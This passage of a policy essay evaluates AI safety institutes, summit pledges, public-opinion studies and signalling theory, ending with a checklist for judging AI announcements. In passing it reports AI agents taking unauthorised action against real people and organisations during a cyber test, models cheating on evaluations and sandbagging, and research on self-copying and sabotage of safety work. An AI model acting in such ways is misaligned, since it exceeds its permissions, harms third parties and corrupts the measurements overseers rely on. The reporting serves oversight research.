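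The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. The UK government allocated it £240 million in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, which comes to £60 million a year if the money covers the four years to 2029/30. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends that over the same four years, its annual budget will rise to about £90 million. The government would have had little reason to keep funding the institute if it had only wanted publicity in 2023.

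The institute took longer to get access to models. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let it test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs considered this a breach of the agreement reached at Bletchley and wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused. The institute has since made arrangements with individual companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later called its access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The tests published in 2026 support his claim that the institute has this access, though ministers tend to praise their own institutes.

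### What the tests found

By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That number measures output and could easily be raised by testing less carefully, so the findings are more informative. In 2026, for example, the institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open models, which no company can recall after release. The best recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

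The most consequential finding came on 1 December 2026. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike its earlier tests, this one had no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time. De Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

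The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with them (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access. These limits applied equally to the older model that failed.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of the test, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency told organisations to reassess their risk, put fewer systems on the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). So a government test changed a government agency's advice. That advice is still only an output until organisations follow it, which the NCSC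 could check by measuring how long they take to install updates.

### When a test goes wrong

Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten runs. In October the institute described how it had tightened security and what work remained. It then published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved this way.

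An agency that cared only about appearances would have wanted to keep this quiet, though it might have failed, because the agents' targets could have complained and OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar incidents that month. But the follow-up reports went further than damage control required, and other testers can learn from them.

The institute has been similarly open about weaknesses in its measurements. It found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also found that limiting computing power can make a model look less capable, because agents solve harder tasks when they can use more. In December 2025 it published the results of an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Such exercises measure whether testers can find a danger,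 which is far more informative about an institute than the number of tests it has run.

### The American centre and the June 2026 order

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That count doesn't mean CAISI has done more than the British institute, because one model may go through several evaluations.

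Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. A private auditor can hardly offer classified testing, which helps explain why a company would volunteer. NIST also lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, so the centre serves industrial policy as well as safety.

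Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed the order that invites companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues set out its terms. A classified process determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software weaknesses.

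The order never directly mentions testing. It gives no purpose for examining a model during those 30 days, apart from deciding whether the model is covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency take the lead, while NIST, whose centre, CAISI, had done those 40 evaluations, is only consulted. In August it was unclear whether the new process would use CAISI's work or run alongside it.

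Early access is useful even without a formal test if the government mainly wants to repair its networks before a new model reaches attackers, and the clearinghouse fits that aim. But industry influence is also visible. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier version of the order in May and that the final one cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It quotes Politico's verdict that the industry had won again.

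The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so thirty days is more time than it sounds. Whether people with the right skills use that time matters more than its length.

### Institutes with less money

Australia signed the texts at both Bletchley and Seoul, but its AI Safety Institute has a budget of only A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million this year. AAP's *AI on a budget* puts the British institute's annual budget at the equivalent of A$120 million, about 16 times Australia's annual average. When senator David Pocock asked why the Australian institute would get so little, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, passionately defended the institute.

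A small institute can still be useful if it draws on a larger one's research and tools. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and collaborate on methods. Britain has also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. Australia doesn't need to repeat every British test, but it needs a few people who can judge whether the results apply there.

The international network of institutes is meant to organise this kind of sharing. It grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. The work is dull and few voters will hear about it,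 but it could matter a good deal, because two countries that test the same model in different ways may reach opposite conclusions about its danger.

The best evidence of cooperation comes from pairs of countries. Britain and the United States agreed to test models together in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, and jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that autumn and winter. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models. By then the partnership had continued through a change of government in both countries.

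### Two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and where experts disagree. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. The British institute coordinated the first version, published in May 2024. The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing views to accept.

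The United Nations has since set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that it found the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.

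The chairs chose not to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. They have a point, but the report also warns that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Readers who accept this will want to know what to do now, and the report doesn't tell them. The panel plans a shorter paper on which kinds of government measures work, which might get close to an answer without recommending any.

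Some evidence suggests that lawmakers have used the older, international report. The incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on it and on a report that the state commissioned, and Chinese law uses the international report's risk categories. A shared list of dangers is a modest contribution to a law, and California had its own experts, so the state could probably have written similar rules without the international report. The influence on China is more striking, because Chinese officials would have been much less likely to use a Californian report.

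It is too early to look for laws that use the UN report. The panel has a three-year mandate and is due to report annually. The two reports overlap, and both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. Some repetition may be worthwhile, since a government that never attended a small summit in England may put more trust in a panel chosen through the UN.

### New names in 2025

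On 14 February 2025, four days after the Paris summit opened, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and new partners in the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

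Sims reported that Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards using AI in defence and national security, and warned that weaknesses in the models could threaten security in those areas.

The institute's research changed less than its name. In the next 18 months it published work on whether models can copy themselves, whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether people will find them harder to oversee. It also helped fund 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. One would expect an institute with "safety" in its name to study these subjects. This decoupling is unusual because the new name made the institute's work sound narrower than it was, which may have protected that work.

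The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

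These changes show how much the bodies depend on political favour. Kyle could rename the institute in a speech because no law defined its purpose, and a less friendly minister could shrink it almost as easily. Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, so Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends policies that reduce risk and also serve another aim governments have. A testing team can help a government spot useful technologies and defend against foreign threats, whatever its ministers think about extreme risks.

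Her advice fits what happened in both countries. One weakness is that an institute serving national security to survive may find it easier to get money for studying hackers than for studying a model that deceives its developers. The British institute has so far managed to study both.

### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the Bletchley summit, but the order of events helps in judging what the summits caused.

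| What exists now | Link to a summit | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | Launched at Bletchley | A smaller or less prominent testing team, since the taskforce and its money came first |
| The American centre | Vice President Kamala Harris announced its predecessor in London on the summit's first day | Some federal testing, perhaps later |
| The network of institutes | Leaders signed a statement of intent at Seoul | Agreements between pairs of countries, which had already begun |
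| The International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at Bletchley | Perhaps nothing similar until the UN panel |
| Britain's extra £120 million | None that is obvious | Much the same |

The case for crediting the summits is strongest for the report. It needed many governments to agree on a chair and nominate experts, which they rarely do without meeting. The world would probably have had some scientific report by 2026 even without the summits, because the UN panel came out of a separate process, the Global Digital Compact of 2024. But that would have been two years later, which is a long delay given how fast AI changes.

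The first £100 million for Britain's institute came before anyone had announced a summit. The latest increase followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Visible danger seems to have raised the budget more than diplomacy did, much as Hurricane Katrina led California to spend more on its levees. But the increase went to an institute that already existed, and without one ministers would have had to start hiring during the scare.

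Summits aren't enough by themselves, since Australia signed the declarations and still spent very little. Britain, by contrast, had a funded team before the summit, a prime minister who wanted something to launch, and officials who stayed with the project afterwards. Sunak's wish for an impressive announcement probably sped up the institute's creation, so in this case the incentive to be seen acting helped.

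### Testing without the power to stop a release

The institutes have produced outcomes, if outcomes include changes in the ability to detect a danger. Britain now knows things about AI and hacking that it could not have known in 2022. Whether this has made anyone safer depends on how others use this knowledge.

Companies can use the AI Security Institute's testing to strengthen their safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving and that the institute works with developers on them, although every system it had tested remained vulnerable. Some of that improvement would have happened without the institute, because companies employ their own testers and don't want news coverage of their products helping criminals.

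The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the limits of this arrangement, because the decision to launch was entirely OpenAI's. From 10 to 13 November, the institute tested the model with its safeguards switched off and found that it could break into a well-protected network. The results supported OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI launched it about a week after the test and may have been right to rely on the safeguards, but the public did not learn of the institute's results until December.

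Most countries are in the same or a weaker position. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

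A testing body can make it easier to put off such a law. When an MP asked how the government was ensuring that AI was developed responsibly, Narayan named the institute first, ahead of a private industry in checking AI systems and regulation "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025, when members of both houses asked about statutory or regulatory powers for the institute itself, ministers had similarly replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That works for a hospital's diagnostic software, but a model that can break into networks is dangerous before any business has adopted it. This doesn't prove that Britain would have passed a law without the institute, but the institute gives ministers something real to point to, which is more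 persuasive than a declaration.

There are good arguments against giving the testers a veto. Companies now hand over unreleased models partly because the institute can't punish them for what it finds, and they might share less with a regulator. Testers with a veto would also worry about being blamed for approving a harmful model, which could make them as cautious as the FDA. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

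A government can also delay a model without giving its testers a veto. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If test results can inform such decisions, the scientists don't have to take part in them. But such informal pressure depends on who is in government, and companies can't easily predict or appeal it.

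The British institute also needs better scrutiny if it is to have more influence. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs were away. The delay reflects poorly on the institute, but it is some evidence that the institute was not seeking publicity, since an agency that was would have accepted sooner.

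Parliament could require developers to let the institute test their most capable models before release, without giving it the power to block a release. This would have dealt with the refusals of 2024 and would keep access from depending on each company's goodwill. Narayan told Reuters in 2026 that the government would consider regulation to require such testing if it seemed likely to help.

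## How visible activity affects trust and pressure for stronger rules

When members of the British parliament ask about AI laws, ministers point to the AI Security Institute. If that answer satisfies voters too, visible activity reduces the pressure for stronger rules, as Edelman feared. But critics can quote a public promise when a government fails to keep it, so the pressure may return. Researchers have studied both effects, mostly in environmental policy.

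### Experiments on reassurance

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict regulation by adopting modest restraints of their own. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The Audubon bird conservation society helped to recruit the activists. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The effect on activists and officials is more worrying because both groups know more about policy than most voters.

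The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Kolcava (2022) points out in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* that an industry can therefore protect itself most easily with a promise that demands little and that every company makes. By that logic, the White House accord of September 2026 would have calmed people more if Microsoft and Amazon had signed it.

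David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect when the easy option was a government policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), they asked people about a carbon tax of $40 per ton and a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they could choose the nudge without giving up the tax.

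In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% backed the carbon tax when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was also available. In a follow-up with 800 people, support fell by about 8 percentage points under each of two descriptions of the tax, though neither drop was quite statistically significant. In the next experiment, with 802 people, support fell much more, from 45% to 26%. Support was 44% when the nudge was about retirement savings instead, which ruled out the possibility that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once.

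Experts reacted in much the same way. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job that influenced policy, 76% supported the carbon tax when asked about it first, compared with 59% when asked about the nudge first. The graduates also rated the tax as slightly less effective than the nudge, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

The problem largely disappeared when people were told how little the nudge would achieve. In the last experiment, asking about the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%, but support was 72% among people who were also given this information. The nudge itself stayed about as popular. A summit host could presumably protect support for stronger rules in the same way, by telling voters that the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, but few hosts will want to.

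The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers measured opinions within minutes. Hagmann and colleagues think nudges affect people by offering false hope that a problem can be solved without much cost. The effect may be weaker for rules on AI developers, because a carbon tax raises voters' own bills, whereas these rules mostly cost the developers money and leave voters with less expense to avoid.

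### What we know about AI

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with an AI summit or pledge. The closest evidence is *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group. It found that 57% of voters would ban a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

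So a milder measure can reduce demand for a harsher one in AI policy too. But the safeguards in the poll question were mandatory, and voters who gave up the ban may have got what they wanted. The same poll found that voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, which suggests a voluntary accord would satisfy fewer of them.

Many Americans are also suspicious of AI companies' motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought that rules proposed by AI companies were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 33% weren't sure. The unsure respondents matter most because a well-staged signing ceremony is more likely to persuade them than to persuade people who already distrust the companies.

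*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged packages of rules with varying features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The experiment measured which rules people prefer, not whether those who prefer government rules would still worry about them after a pledge.

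It is also unclear whether visible activity affects demand for rules through trust. A survey of 1,099 Americans in 2023, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support AI regulation, while people who trusted the industry were usually less likely to. If trust causes these differences, an empty gesture could weaken support for rules twice, first by raising trust in companies and then by lowering trust in government when people find out the gesture was empty. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no clear link between support for regulation and trust in either technology firms or government, so this reasoning is shaky.

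Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively by showing a random half of their respondents a news report about the White House accord, then asking everyone whether the law should require outside audits. About 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in support from 60% to 50%. A third group could read the same report with an added sentence saying that the accord has no penalties, to test whether this disclosure limits any fall in support, as it did with the carbon tax.

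Visible activity has so far not come close to ending public demand for stronger rules. After three years of summits and pledges, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. Demand might have been even higher without the summits, but most voters clearly think governments need to do more.

### Promises that critics can quote

Voluntary action might increase support for a law by leading people to think a subject needs rules. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) contrasts this hypothesis with the reassurance hypothesis, using examples such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Publicity about a broken promise could also increase support for a law.

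Kolcava tested the effect of accusing companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they help the environment. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults read about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. One group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about companies' voluntary efforts, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. The last group read about the same efforts, followed by an accusation of greenwashing.

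The accusation made people think less of self-regulation, but it barely increased their demand for new laws. One reason may be that many people already had firm views on plastic and cars. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to increase their support for regulation. Kolcava concludes that petitions and organised campaigns are a better check on companies than shifts in general opinion.

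Criticism of governments may have more effect. Under the Paris climate agreement, countries choose their own targets and report on them publicly, much as leaders did with their gifts at the Nuclear Security Summits. In survey experiments for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that foreign criticism increased Americans' support for honouring the agreement. Criticism worked better against a government that had kept part of its promise than against one that had done nothing, but the partly compliant government could blunt it with a good reply.

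Governments may also improve only what critics are watching. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She found that criticized governments often reduced some violations while continuing or even increasing others. Similarly, an AI company under pressure to publish a safety framework could do so while spending less on the testing behind it.

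The AI summits have given organised critics some commitments to cite. British MPs could hold developers to the testing agreed at Bletchley, and critics of the Paris summit could point to the proposals planned at Seoul. Both complaints came from people who follow the subject closely, as Kolcava's result would suggest, and both relied on a specific promise, which a text that only "takes note" of things does not contain.

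### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, depending on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests match.

Suppose a new model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows the figure. The government wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the danger requires, while the developer wants them to be 0.1 looser. The government can't believe a precise figure, because the developer would always understate it, but it can believe a vague statement. If the developer calls the model "safe" below 0.7 and "dangerous" above, the government will choose the midpoint of each range, setting strictness at 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose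 model is at exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between them. Below 0.7 it prefers the looser rules, and above 0.7 it prefers the stricter ones, so it gains nothing by lying.

As the developer's interests move away from the government's, the line dividing developers who say "safe" from those who don't rises. When the developer wants rules that are 0.25 looser, the line reaches 1, every developer says "safe", and the government learns nothing from the word. A vague declaration may therefore be the most that the other side can believe, so vagueness doesn't prove bad faith. But a vague declaration becomes worthless when the signatories want very different things.

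A costly signal is more persuasive because an insincere sender would not think it worth sending. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs by spending money upfront, as Britain did when it funded a testing team. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that will hurt it later if it breaks its word, such as a promise that voters will remember.

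When a company commits to a pledge, its expected loss from cheating is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose signing the pledge earns a company goodwill worth 10, and breaking it carries a penalty of 20. If outsiders detect one violation in four, a company that intends to cheat expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it signs. Signing begins to distinguish honest companies from cheaters only when outsiders detect more than half of violations. No penalty is large enough to deter cheating if nobody checks, and companies that are caught but not penalized suffer little beyond embarrassment.

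*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) makes the best theoretical case for voluntary pledges, but only for pledges with penalties for breaking them. In its mathematical model, developers race for dominance with a new AI technology. Punishing every developer that takes risks can leave society worse off, but letting developers choose whether to commit, and punishing those that break their commitments, gave good results in every scenario of a short race. The punishment can come from an institution or from the other developers.

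In a different model, from *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. This trade-off may be worthwhile for packaging, but it is worse for a technology whose abilities change within months.

### Different audiences

Audiences can differ on whether the same event shows real commitment or is only talk. Voters watching the White House accord saw a president backed by the leading AI companies, while a lawyer or an auditor would have noticed that it lacked penalties and definitions. An official in Beijing might have concluded that Washington would not bind American companies, so China had no reason to bind its own.

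A government can also choose vague wording because it has to address several audiences. Papyshev and Chan argue in *Fugazi regulation for AI* that governments tolerate unenforceable AI principles to balance innovation against uncertainty. Such principles can reassure the public without frightening investors. If this is right, the vagueness comes from a conflict between aims, and a government that resolved the conflict could write clearer rules.

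Voters matter to foreign governments too, because they decide whether to punish a leader for breaking a promise. In a survey experiment for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. A public promise on AI should be more believable abroad when voters at home would notice a retreat. This again favours specific promises, since most voters will never learn that a government has failed to develop "shared understandings".

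### Delayed rules in Brussels and London

The European Union's AI Act went further than any summit text, and its commitments were legally binding. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect six days before the deadline and delayed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

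Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the omnibus's aims as reducing the regulatory burden and addressing acknowledged implementation problems. Those problems were real, since companies need technical standards to show that they comply with the act, and much of the work on those standards was late. Enforcing duties before anyone had explained how to meet them would have been a poor way to protect the public.

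The critics want different things. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. Civil society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both can fairly ask what the EU will do with the 16 months.

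The delay affected only part of the act. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and Tanner and colleagues note that the transparency rules took effect on schedule in August 2026. The amendments also banned more uses of AI. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which suggests it had not lost interest in the law.

The delay may still make the next deadline less believable. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, while those that waited did not, and both will remember this in 2027. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to whether companies had what they needed to comply. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was probably wise, because outsiders can check a date more easily than an official judgement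 of readiness. The act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. The Guardian reported in *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) that ministers also feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. A few months later, the newspaper reported that they were planning a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The short bill they had first planned would have required companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models.

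Britain still relied on existing regulators for each sector in August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). In two years, ministers had gone from promising binding rules to saying they would consider compulsory tests.

The reported reasons for the delay were relations with Washington, investment and a wider bill. They did not include the institute having made a law unnecessary, so the delay is more consistent with great-power politics and industry influence than with the claim that visible activity replaces regulation.

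The EU had written a date into law, so to postpone it, it had to propose an amendment, defend it for eight months and win a vote in parliament. British ministers had set no date for their bill, so they could delay it without asking anyone. The EU still looks worse in the headlines because it missed a date set in law. Politicians get most of the credit for a law when they pass it, but companies' costs arrive when the duties apply, and a date in the statute is one of the few things that makes those duties hard to put off.

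### A checklist for outsiders

Somebody who hears an announcement about AI can ask six questions on the day and return to them a year later.

1. Additionality: What does this add to what the signatories were already doing or had promised? A year later, what work exists that nobody had planned before?
2. Money: Is there a budget, and is it new? A year later, how much have they spent, and is there funding for the next year?
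3. Named owner: Who is responsible, and can that person stop or change anything? A year later, is anyone still in the job?
4. Deadline: When is a result due, as opposed to a meeting? A year later, did they meet the date, move it or drop it?
5. Independent checking: Who will check, who pays them, and will they publish? A year later, have they published anything that embarrassed the people they were checking?
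6. Consequence for failure: What happens to those who miss the target? A year later, has it happened to anyone?

The power of whoever is responsible for the work matters more than their title. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade argue in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that an AI developer's ethics office is not merely symbolic if it has real power in the organisation.

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework for comparing eight governments' AI policies ties each score to a specific provision and records what evidence is missing and when the search ended. An outsider who does the same on the day a policy is announced can't quietly change the standard a year later. The framework covers only what policies provide on paper and how ready institutions are to carry them out, so a later review of what happened in practice needs another method.

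The table applies the six questions to four examples, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | New Delhi declaration | White House accord | Super Intelligence Force | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additionality | None visible | Partial, mostly in auditing and board oversight | Some, in making agencies agree | High, especially for unreleased models |
| Money | None promised | Companies pay, amounts unknown | None reported | £66 million a year |
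| Named owner | None | A board committee at each company | Jay Clayton | Henry de Zoete |
| Deadline | None | December and January, for setting up controls | 12 February 2027 | None for results |
| Independent checking | None | Auditors whom the companies choose | None built in | MPs, and readers of its published methods |
| Consequence for failure | None | None in the text | None stated | Ministers can cut its budget |

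Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The institute has no deadline for results, yet it has produced far more evidence about dangerous models than the accord or the task force, which both have deadlines. A deadline helps with a single task, such as hiring an auditor, but continuing work depends more on money and staff. The budget is probably the most informative thing to look at on announcement day, because it is quick to check and expensive to fake. A year later, an independent report is more informative.

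Tanner and colleagues report that the experts and officials at their July discussion broadly agreed that independent evaluation needs to extend beyond the government institutes. The participants also wanted more data on how AI behaves in real use, though they acknowledged that it would be hard to collect. Wider evaluation and better data would both make the second look much easier, as would the compliance reports that Wang and colleagues recommend.

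### Where the checklist misleads

Secret work scores badly on most of these questions even when it is useful. The US Commerce Department's quiet reviews of AI models would have done so until journalists found out about them, and a working incident channel between Washington and Beijing might never produce a public record. One remedy is to let someone with security clearance publish a verdict without the details, roughly as the inspector general who tested American airport security did.

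Early checks can also make slow diplomacy look worse than it is. Ukraine's and Mexico's 2010 uranium pledges were both unfinished after a year, but both countries completed the work in 2012. The Bletchley declaration would also have scored badly, although the same summit led to the International AI Safety Report. It makes sense for outsiders to check international agreements again after two or three years, provided they choose the later date at the start.

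Officials and companies who know the questions can also prepare for them. They can name an owner without giving that person authority, or set a deadline for something they were about to do anyway. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that adding committees, audits and reports can even weaken an organisation's control over its AI systems, because it spreads authority among people who each control only part of the system. The paper offers no data, and it is more about organisations that use AI than about governments. But if the argument is right, an outsider who gave a point for every new committee could end up rewarding changes that weaken control.

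A policy can also do well on all six questions and still be a poor use of money, as many of the year 2000 repairs probably were. The checklist helps show whether people mean to do what they announced, but judging whether the work is worth doing requires evidence about the danger.
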